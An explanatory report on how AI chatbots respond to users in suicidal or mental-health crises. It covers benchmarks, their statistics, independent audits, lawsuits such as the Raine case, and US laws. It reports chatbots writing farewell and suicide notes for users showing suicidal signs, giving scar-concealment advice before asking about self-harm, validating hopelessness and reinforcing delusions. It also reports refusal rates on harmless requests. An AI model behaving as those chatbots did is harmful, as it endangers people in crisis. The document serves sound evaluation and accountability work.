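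4. The software reports, for each of these five dimensions, the share of relevant conversations that showed best practice, a lesser fault or a high potential for harm.

Within each dimension, the judge checks for the most serious faults first. The first fault it finds sets the rating, and the judge then moves on to the next dimension. In early versions, the judge received the whole rubric at once, and nobody could tell why it had chosen a rating. Asking one question at a time shows the developer which fault to fix, but any lesser faults in the same dimension go unreported.

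VERA-MH grades only the chatbot's text, not banners, alerts or human reviewers. Each conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones. The test is available only in English, and its personas mostly reflect life in the United States.

A model judge is useful only if clinicians would mostly agree with it. Bentley and colleagues checked this on an earlier version of the test, which had only ten personas. The clinicians' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. The judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, and three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

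The judge seems to be about as consistent as another clinician, which is good enough for comparing chatbots. When the researchers treated it as one more individual rater, overall agreement was 0.76, practically the same as among the clinicians alone. The judge's agreement with the majority of three clinicians doesn't show that it is more reliable than a clinician, because a majority is steadier than any one person and so easier to match.

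The four judges are less good at catching the worst replies. They caught between 77 and 85 per cent of the ratings where most clinicians saw a high potential for harm. Each judge also gave nearly the same ratings over five runs, with agreement of 0.92 to 0.98, so running the same judge again won't catch much of what it missed. Bentley and colleagues suggest pooling several judges and not relying on a single model to grade itself.

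The clinicians had more doubts about the simulated users. They typically rated the realism of these users' writing as 3 out of 5. The researchers had instructed the simulated users how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' judgements of openness matched those instructions only 36.5 per cent of the time. People who hide their suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so testers need to be sure that a test includes them.

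### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

A perfect score doesn't show that a model never fails. Suppose it gives a harmful reply in a share *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no harmful reply in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

A run of 1,000 tests without a failure rules out only failure rates above 0.3 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of tests, and the developer needs about 47,000 tests in total.

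At ChatGPT's scale, these differences in failure rate affect many people. If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's 2025 weekly estimate had one conversation about suicide, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would affect 3,600 of them every week, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would affect 120.

The same arithmetic applies to other small numbers. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075 per cent of harmless requests and Opus 4.1 refused none. One refusal in about 1,300 requests would produce the first figure. If the test was that size, Opus 4.1 could refuse up to 0.23 per cent of harmless requests and still have refused none in the test, so the results would be no reason to think that it refuses less than Opus 4.5.

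Money is probably not the main obstacle to larger tests. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that evaluating one provider with VERA-MH costs about $220 for 200 conversations. At that rate, 30,000 conversations would cost about $33,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

It is much harder to make test conversations independent than to run more of them. Thirty thousand conversations with 100 personas would be 300 with each. If a chatbot fails with a kind of person whom none of the personas resembles, more runs with the same personas won't reveal it. Real conversations are more varied, but few are relevant. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, so a random sample would need 60 million messages to include 30,000 relevant ones. A classifier could find them faster, but it would tend to miss messages that express suicidal thinking indirectly.

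Even more tests are needed if the judge misses some harmful replies. If it catches only 80 per cent of them, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ (0.8 × *n*), where *n* is the number of tests. A thousand tests with no reported failure would then rule out only rates above about 0.38 per cent, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 37,500 such tests.

### Who decides what counts as appropriate

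These calculations depend on what counts as a failure, and each developer defines that for itself. Anthropic bases its definition of an "appropriate" reply partly on its own view of Claude's ideal character. The main measure in OpenAI's system cards is whether a reply breaks OpenAI's own policy, as judged by other language models. A cold reply that gives only a hotline number would presumably pass, though OpenAI describes such a reply as a violation in its Model Spec.

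There is a fair argument for this arrangement, since a developer has to know whether its model learned the rules it was taught, and clinicians who disagree with one another can't supply a single standard instead. But outsiders may judge the same product differently. A month after OpenAI reported gains in every under-18 category, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

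Graders can also misapply the rules. When GPT-5.5 scored unusually low on hateful content, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy permits, and published the correction. But developers are less likely to investigate a high score than a low one, so errors that raise a model's score are more likely to go uncorrected.

Definitions and tests also change from one card to the next. The updated GPT-5 scored 93.3 per cent on self-harm intent in October 2025, while GPT-5.3 Instant, a later model, scored 84.6 per cent on self-harm in the August 2026 card. The policies, graders and test conversations had all changed in between, so the lower score doesn't show that ChatGPT had become more dangerous. OpenAI could make progress much easier to follow by also running every new model on one fixed set of conversations.

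Shared tests would let people compare companies too. In September 2026, OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, an open test made with more than 80 licensed experts. Most earlier tests focused on emergencies, but MentalHealthBench also covers everyday problems. However, a developer can train its model to pass an open test. VERA-MH makes this harder by generating new conversations each time, but its personas are public and don't change. An independent body could run the test itself and keep some personas secret, so that developers couldn't prepare for those personas or publish only their best results.

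## What independent tests of released chatbots found

Outside researchers have tested released chatbots in tens of thousands of conversations. The newest models almost never encourage suicide openly, but they still respond badly when the signs of danger are indirect, when a user presents a request as a writing task, or when the problem is something other than suicide.

### Open encouragement has become rare

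In the largest test, published in August 2026, the non-profit Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users and 77 versions of models from eight developers. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases. AI models scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

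Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models more often helped people reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The 50,000 conversations were spread across 77 models, or about 650 each, so "almost no cases" is weaker evidence about any single model than the total suggests. Even 650 conversations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.46 per cent, and some of those conversations were about psychosis or mania. The failure rate in ordinary use could also be far lower, because ordinary users are seldom as difficult as those in Transluce's test.

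About a year after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, a team at Northeastern University repeatedly tried to get around the safeguards of eight chatbots. According to the university's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, most of the chatbots withstood these attempts on suicide and self-harm, where the same researchers had earlier found few safeguards.

In statements to Axios, the developers didn't dispute Transluce's findings. OpenAI said it saw "encouraging progress", Google said Gemini continues to improve, and Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards work and where they could be better. None of the companies answered Northeastern's researchers.

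### A helpline and harmful material in the same reply

Many of the failures Transluce still found occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models will help with creative writing even when details suggest the story is about the user's own suicide. In a few cases, they helped with preparations for death, such as farewell notes to relatives.

In an invented example, a woman says over several messages that she has lost hope and is putting her affairs in order, then asks for help with a letter to her sister. The chatbot says it is worried about her, gives a helpline number and writes a moving goodbye letter. A test that checks only for a helpline would pass this reply. Transluce scores each behaviour separately, so its judges can record both the helpful parts of the reply and the harmful letter.

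Axios reports that chatbots increasingly express concern and supply harmful material in the same reply. This is an improvement, because older models were more likely to supply the material without any expression of concern, but the woman still gets her letter. One likely cause is that a model can learn to mention support and to finish the task as two separate habits, and then do both in one reply. To refuse the letter, it has to connect the request with what she said earlier. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that".

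Testers from Common Sense Media found the same fault in Claude. Their report, *Claude*, covers models available in 2026, such as Opus 4.6, and calls the fault the "warning plus instructions" pattern. In one test Claude explained how to conceal scars and only then asked whether they came from self-harm, which it should have asked first. Claude also wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story.

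A ban on farewell letters would be too broad, because people with terminal illnesses and novelists also write them. The chatbot's mistake is writing one after the user has shown signs of suicidal thinking.

### Recognising a crisis but giving incomplete help

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The research it covers appears to be *DistressBench* (2026), a test by Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests.

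Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own list of criteria for a good reply, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5 per cent of the draft criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Three language models then graded replies from 25 models. The best model met 88.4 per cent of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4 per cent. The clinicians' sample replies met 98.7 per cent, though the clinicians could see the criteria while writing.

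| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give useful resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did well at avoiding mistakes but less well at taking useful steps. The result for calming the situation is more worrying than the very low median for disclaimers. The disclaimer result matters least because the drafting instructions put a disclaimer criterion in every conversation, and clinicians agreed poorly on whether replies had met it (kappa = 0.27).

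The finding about resources is milder than TIME's headline suggests. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had specified. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that only 5.5 per cent offered no route to human help at any point. The share of recognised crises with no route to help was therefore roughly

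0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 0.019, or about 2 per cent.

Most of the other replies were incomplete or too general. For example, a chatbot might suggest seeing a therapist to a person in immediate danger, when the clinicians wanted it to give an emergency number.

Models also did no better when the danger was more urgent. The average score was 70.0 per cent when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9 per cent when the user was acting on it. One model returned no text in 7.5 per cent of conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2 per cent of conversations with a pattern of escalation but only 0.8 per cent of those about planning suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have scored each blank reply as safe.

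### Indirect signs and long conversations

Mpathic, a company whose suicide benchmark was designed by 50 clinicians, tested six leading models in 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Axios reported in May 2026 that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged gradually. Mpathic also tested conversations about eating disorders.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, explain how kind replies can make a user feel worse over time. For example, a depressed user says that everything is hopeless and all their fault, and the chatbot replies that their wish to withdraw is understandable. The user feels understood, withdraws further and returns with a bleaker message, which the chatbot also validates. No single reply breaks a rule against encouraging self-harm, but together the replies can strengthen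 the user's hopelessness.

To look for such loops, the researchers simulated 30 kinds of user by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to take a risk. Each simulated user talked to each of nine models three times, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns, and a model judge rated every turn on 13 kinds of risk. Concerning behaviour was worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and it tended to increase as conversations went on. A conversation could end as soon as the simulated user had drawn out a violation, which may have affected this trend. The researchers also found that reducing one kind of risk could increase another.

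Newer models were safer than older ones in this audit, except for Grok. The newest models it tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are now well out of date, so the audit's lasting value is its method. Nature Medicine published the method as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), with a study that compared the automated ratings with clinicians' judgement.

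Long conversations can make a model less safe, but in a study of simulated users with delusions, described by 404 Media, the safer models became more cautious as the chats continued. This suggests that a model can use a long history as evidence that something is wrong.

Common Sense Media's testers told Claude about suicidal thoughts and then asked about harmful substances. Claude refused and gave crisis resources. When they asked about the substances again in a new chat, it gave detailed information, even with its memory features switched on. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to keep ChatGPT from losing this kind of history between chats.

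### Other conditions

The safeguards for suicide don't seem to extend to related problems. Researchers at Northeastern tested chatbots on 16 conditions, including eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder and postpartum depression. The newest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81 per cent of the time on sensitive mental health questions. Chatbots gave harmful information even when the invented user was a minor, and they failed more often when the researchers hid the user's intent.

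The researchers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so the 81 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. The inconsistency between subjects is more informative, because some models were guarded about gambling or insomnia but quite forthcoming about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which are far more dangerous, according to Cansu Canca, one of the researchers. Her colleague Annika Schoene asks why companies haven't extended the protections they built for suicide to other subjects. Part of the reason may be that developers improve what they measure, and OpenAI published no scores on teenagers' eating disorders until August 2026.

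### What the 2025 tests found

In August 2025 the research organisation RAND published a test of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. The chatbots generally refused the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still do harm, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Gemini was the least likely to answer any question, even a request for basic statistics. This finding about Gemini is out of date, because Cantor, Huang and colleagues put 30 graded questions to newer models in February and March 2026 and found that Gemini answered directly 73.9 per cent of the time, more often than ChatGPT (*Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, 2026).

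The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate classified as dangerous more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to prompts written as if by 13-year-olds, including farewell notes for an invented girl. OpenAI has since replaced the model and added its rules for teenagers, so the overall rate no longer describes ChatGPT. Transluce's results show that the weakness with farewell notes has lasted longer.

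Common Sense Media's November assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI (2025) also compared short and long conversations. The chatbots often answered a clear statement of distress well, but in long conversations they missed hints and got distracted. Torney, quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, credited the companies with necessary improvements on suicide but said they still failed on other conditions. Meta replied that it had updated its product since the testing. Later tests show that models have improved, but they don't contradict the general pattern.

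### Companion apps, therapy apps and other languages

General assistants have mostly done better than companion apps. For a study in JAMA Network Open in October 2025, researchers posed as teenagers in crisis with 25 chatbots, both general assistants and companions. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that the companions handled the crises worse. The general assistants still failed to refer the teenager to outside help in about a quarter of conversations.

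Chatbots that present themselves as friends may be especially prone to agreeing with users. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, gave ten therapy and companion bots clearly unwise proposals from fictional teenagers, such as avoiding all human contact for a month. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals they received. The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but none of the ten bots opposed every proposal it received.

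Chatbots made for mental health aren't necessarily safer than general ones. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. The specialised chatbots fell short when users showed suicidal behaviour. Their quality also varies widely. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. It rates one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk but also identifies a safer design. A specialised app can follow up with a parent or clinician in ways that a general assistant usually doesn't, but users can't tell from its name whether it will.

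There is little evidence about languages other than English. DistressBench is entirely in English and assumes US crisis services, and Rein and colleagues make no claim about other countries. VERA-MH has the same limits. A model could detect suicidal thoughts expressed in Portuguese and still give an American phone number, or miss an idiom that a local clinician would understand. Translating the test messages would catch the wrong phone number, but only people who know how suicidal users write in that language could test properly for missed idioms.

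### Why outside results differ from developers' scores

Many testers use the developer interface, or API, which lets software send messages to a model without going through the consumer app. It makes large tests much cheaper, but it leaves out some of the app's instructions and safeguards. Cantor and colleagues measured how much this matters by sending each of their 30 questions 100 times through each route to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. This table gives the share of replies that answered the question directly:

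| Questions | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |

A direct answer is sometimes appropriate, such as when a student asks for suicide statistics, so the figures for all questions don't show which models are safer. On the very high-risk questions, where a direct answer is much harder to defend, the consumer apps were clearly safer.

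Transluce, however, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that models were not generally safer in the consumer app, apart from helpline banners. Both results may be right. Cantor and colleagues sent single questions, which a filter can recognise fairly easily, while Transluce ran conversations and scored behaviour that filters may not cover, such as reinforcing a delusion. Transluce's comparison also covered only three companies' products and did not include Grok or Llama.

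Transluce had to test older models such as GPT-4o through the developer interface, because the companies had removed them from their apps. It acknowledges that these models may have behaved differently in the apps. If the apps made them safer, Transluce's comparison overstates how much chatbots have improved.

The model's version can matter as much as the route. Developers change their products every few weeks, so a test that takes months to publish may describe a model that few people still use. The newest models Transluce tested date from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A newer version isn't always better. In DistressBench, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9 per cent, while Muse Spark 1.2 scored 88.4 per cent.

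Another problem is that test accounts may not represent a chatbot's intended users. Common Sense Media tested Claude with accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic allows only adults. This was a fair test of whether Claude would detect underage users, and Claude kept talking to testers even after substantial evidence that they were teenagers. But some answers that Common Sense Media considered too mature for a teenager would have been fine for adults. New accounts also lack the history that some safeguards use.

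Testers also disagree about what a good reply is. Common Sense Media wants chatbots to hand users over to human care quickly, and criticises Claude for asking so many follow-up questions. It praised Claude for telling a tester with symptoms of psychosis that it would not keep engaging. This praise conflicts with OpenAI's rule against quitting a conversation and with Judd and colleagues' warning that users could feel abandoned.

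DistressBench also conflicts with developers' rules in a less obvious way. The judges grade only the final reply, and in 21 per cent of the multi-turn conversations in the sample of 200, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but not in that reply. A chatbot trained to give a helpline once, and to repeat it only if the danger grew, could lose marks for following its instructions. Rein and colleagues found some support for this kind of explanation. They showed models their own failed replies beside replies that met the missing criterion, without saying which was which. The models usually preferred their own replies, but could nearly always identify the compliant one when given the written criterion. This suggests that the models had learned a different standard, but the experiment can't show which standard is better for the user.

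Tests with different standards can rank chatbots differently. Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet in Northeastern's test, but in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, Grok 4 had the worst score for concerning behaviour and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best. Northeastern's test measured how well a model resisted requests for harmful information, while the audit mainly measured whether it validated or encouraged a vulnerable user. A model can easily do well on one and badly on the other, though the tests may also have used different versions of the models.

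### The testers' interests

Independent testers also have interests. Mpathic sells advice to leading AI laboratories, so it benefits if they decide they need more clinical testing, but it may also not want to embarrass a customer. Its launch announcement, carried by the US broadcaster WBOC, quotes outside experts who praise the benchmark, but this is weak evidence because Mpathic chose the quotes.

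Scale AI has a closer connection to a company it tested. Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in it in 2025, and Meta's Muse models took the top three places in DistressBench. There is still some reason to trust the result, because another Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, came last and a panel of entirely different judges produced almost the same ranking. Reply length is a more serious concern, because a longer reply has more chances to meet each criterion, but someone in crisis may not read it all. The winning model's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the model fell from first to seventh.

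One of the lead researchers on the Nature Medicine audit works for Microsoft AI, whose chatbot, Copilot, wasn't among the nine models tested. The audit ran on Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released, and an Anthropic model scored best. Judges built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave closely matching scores (a correlation of 0.9), which is a useful check.

Transluce relied on the companies it was evaluating to provide data about real users and access to their apps. But it has published the transcripts, simulated users and scoring rules, so a reader who suspects that it scored OpenAI too leniently can rescore the same conversations.

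## Deaths, lawsuits and laws as outside checks

Outside testers mostly work with invented users, and developers decide what data about real users to share. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over real conversations and internal documents, and a law can make it publish information it would otherwise keep private. But as of December 2026, none of the cases below had produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

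### What the Raine complaint says about the flags

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's software detected his crisis for months and that the company failed to act.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and uploaded image for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age. By March he was using the chatbot for nearly four hours a day.

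A service that looks at each message separately could dismiss many of these flags as possible false alarms. That is much harder when they all come from one account. If the scores were accurate, so that messages scored at 90 per cent concerned self-harm nine times in ten, then at least

23 × 0.9 + 158 × 0.5 ≈ 100

of the flagged messages really did concern self-harm. Yet the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide, scored 0 per cent. This is the weakness of a classifier that doesn't take earlier messages into account.

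The family alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation with Adam, although its software blocked requests for copyrighted text. That comparison is weak because ending a conversation may leave a suicidal person alone, and blocking copyrighted text carries no such risk. The more serious allegation is that OpenAI could have sent the messages to human reviewers but chose not to.

The complaint doesn't explain how the family's lawyers obtained the scores. They show what OpenAI could have seen in its own records if the company stored them at the time, but only what it could have detected if the lawyers ran the messages through the same software later. The complaint also says that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI was running one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in early 2025 the company wasn't yet searching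 conversations for self-harm, so possibly nobody was looking at the flags.

### The alleged changes to the rules

The family also says OpenAI weakened its rules twice before Adam died:

| Date | What the rules said | What the family argues |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and don't "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety |
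| February 2025 | Take "extra care in risky situations"; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content | OpenAI no longer banned the subject outright |

The quoted rules support a narrower claim than the family makes. A person who writes that they feel suicidal isn't obviously asking for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, so the 2022 text didn't clearly require a refusal. The February 2025 version still barred the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm, as the complaint acknowledges.

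The dates are also weaker evidence than they seem. The complaint says Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the second change. But a worsening crisis could also have increased his use. The new text in February doesn't prove that ChatGPT changed the same day. Training records could show whether it did, and the court can order OpenAI to produce them.

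The family says that ChatGPT offered to help Adam write a suicide note and discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of his plans. If it did, it violated every version of its written policy. The family has a stronger argument about what the policy left out. The policy told the model to stay in the conversation, but the passages quoted in the complaint include no further steps to take if the danger kept growing.

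The family wants OpenAI to restore an outright refusal rule. Research on asking about suicide gives little support for that, and a refusal might have ended one of the few conversations in which Adam was open about his thoughts. A group of clinicians proposed a less drastic rule in a September 2025 open letter, which the complaint quotes. ChatGPT would answer any suicidal statement by saying that it isn't human and can't provide the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or a crisis line. OpenAI's Model Spec treats a very similar reply as a violation.

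In the complaint, the family also criticises OpenAI's tests. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. The family infers that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts before releasing it. The multi-turn test was newer and may also have used harder conversations, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a perfect score on single prompts was poor evidence of how GPT-4o would respond to a teenager who sent thousands of messages.

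### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, Claims Journal (2025) reports. Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. They also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and about people who had ignored his requests for help.

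Both sides could be right about the replies, because a chatbot can recommend help and supply something harmful in the same conversation, as Transluce later found in its tests. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, which would be about one referral to help for every 12 or 13 mentions. But one reply can contain several mentions, so this ratio isn't the share of replies that pointed to help.

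OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision. Outsiders can't check either side's selection until they can read the full record.

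OpenAI's filing, as quoted by Futurism, also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's own policies weaken the misuse argument, because the company had been writing rules for conversations with suicidal users since at least May 2024 and so clearly expected such people to use ChatGPT.

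*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* describes a further defence, Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. Plaintiffs in cases like this one reply that their claims concern the product's design, such as its memory and humanlike manner, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Section 230 is also a poor fit for chatbots because they generate their own replies.

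### The other cases in late 2026

In the first prominent case of this kind, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, but left open whether the chatbot was a "product". The judge also refused to dismiss the company's two founders from the case, according to Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents families in these lawsuits. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, Mondaq reports. The court therefore never decided whether the design was defective, and there was no trial at which the evidence would have become public.

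The Raine case and others now form a single California proceeding in San Francisco, called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The original cases concern GPT-4o and came from several counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

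By 1 December the proceeding covered 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which would require them to prove a defect but not carelessness.

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about philosophy, and later helped with arrangements for after Mathias's death without ending the conversation or alerting emergency services. Mathias died months after OpenAI introduced the safeguards it announced in 2025. If the allegations are true, those safeguards failed too, and OpenAI couldn't blame rules it had since replaced.

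States have begun to sue as well. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Nine state courts, including Florida's, now have similar claims before them.

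These suits may be easier to win than the families' cases. To show that a company misled parents, a state generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death. It can compare the company's public statements with what the company knew. Unfortunately, the suits could also lead developers to publish less about their safeguards, since a state could later call any public claim false.

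### An adult who told nobody else

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

Most safeguards built for teenagers wouldn't apply to an adult like her, who has no linked parent to alert. OpenAI later added a Trusted Contact feature, but it works only if the user has already named someone, and a person who hides her thoughts from everyone she knows may not want to do that. Referring her to a professional also achieves little if she already sees one and hasn't told them about these thoughts.

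Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who helped run RAND's 2025 test of chatbots, says doctors have to intervene when they think a patient is at high risk, and can even have the person held against their will. He says chatbots have no such responsibility and have mostly handed the problem back to the user (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*).

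If chatbots had the doctor's duty, Sophie might have got help. She might also have told the chatbot nothing, since she hadn't told her therapist, who could have intervened. We can't tell from her death which is more likely. A cautious chatbot could ask someone like Sophie what makes it hard to tell the therapist and offer to help write a first sentence to say or send. This would leave the decision with her, but it wouldn't work if she refused.

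### What a death can and can't show

The record of a death can show that a safeguard failed in a real conversation, which a test with an invented user can't do. It can also show how the failure developed over months. It is much harder to tell whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently.

In California, plaintiffs usually have to show that a defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one. So Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't by themselves clear OpenAI of liability, and a bad reply may be most dangerous to someone already at risk.

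Lawsuits also provide almost no evidence of how often chatbots contribute to deaths. A case reaches court only if someone finds the chats, suspects a connection and finds a lawyer. The Raines say they would never have known about ChatGPT's role if they hadn't searched their son's devices. Some of the 33 suits concern people who survived. Chatbots may have contributed to far more deaths than there are suits, and some suits may concern deaths to which they didn't contribute.

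Counting every user who died would not solve the problem. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 13,800 a week. In late 2025 about a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT weekly. If users died at the same rate as everyone else, then

13,800 × 0.10 ≈ 1,400

of them would die each week even if ChatGPT had no effect at all. Altman made a similar estimate in September 2025. The complaint quotes him as saying that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died.

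If ChatGPT raised or lowered that rate by 5 per cent, about 70 more or 70 fewer people would die each week. Individual cases would look much the same either way, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

### What the laws require

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has the most direct requirements. It covers "companion chatbots", defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes customer-service bots and some others. Whether it covers general assistants depends on how courts read that definition.

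An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish the details on its website. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

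From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. That number will be hard to interpret. Suppose two services each have 50,000 conversations with suicidal users. The first shows a referral in 45,000 of them and in 405,000 other conversations, while the second shows one in 20,000 of them and in 5,000 others. The first would report 18 times as many referrals but would have shown one in only about twice as many of the conversations that needed it. A useful report would also estimate how many of those conversations the service missed.

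New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It also requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Unlike California, New York doesn't require operators to publish the protocol or report figures.

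In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC could obtain internal error rates that outsiders lack, but the public will benefit only if the agency publishes them.

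Other countries mostly regulate content, age and deception:

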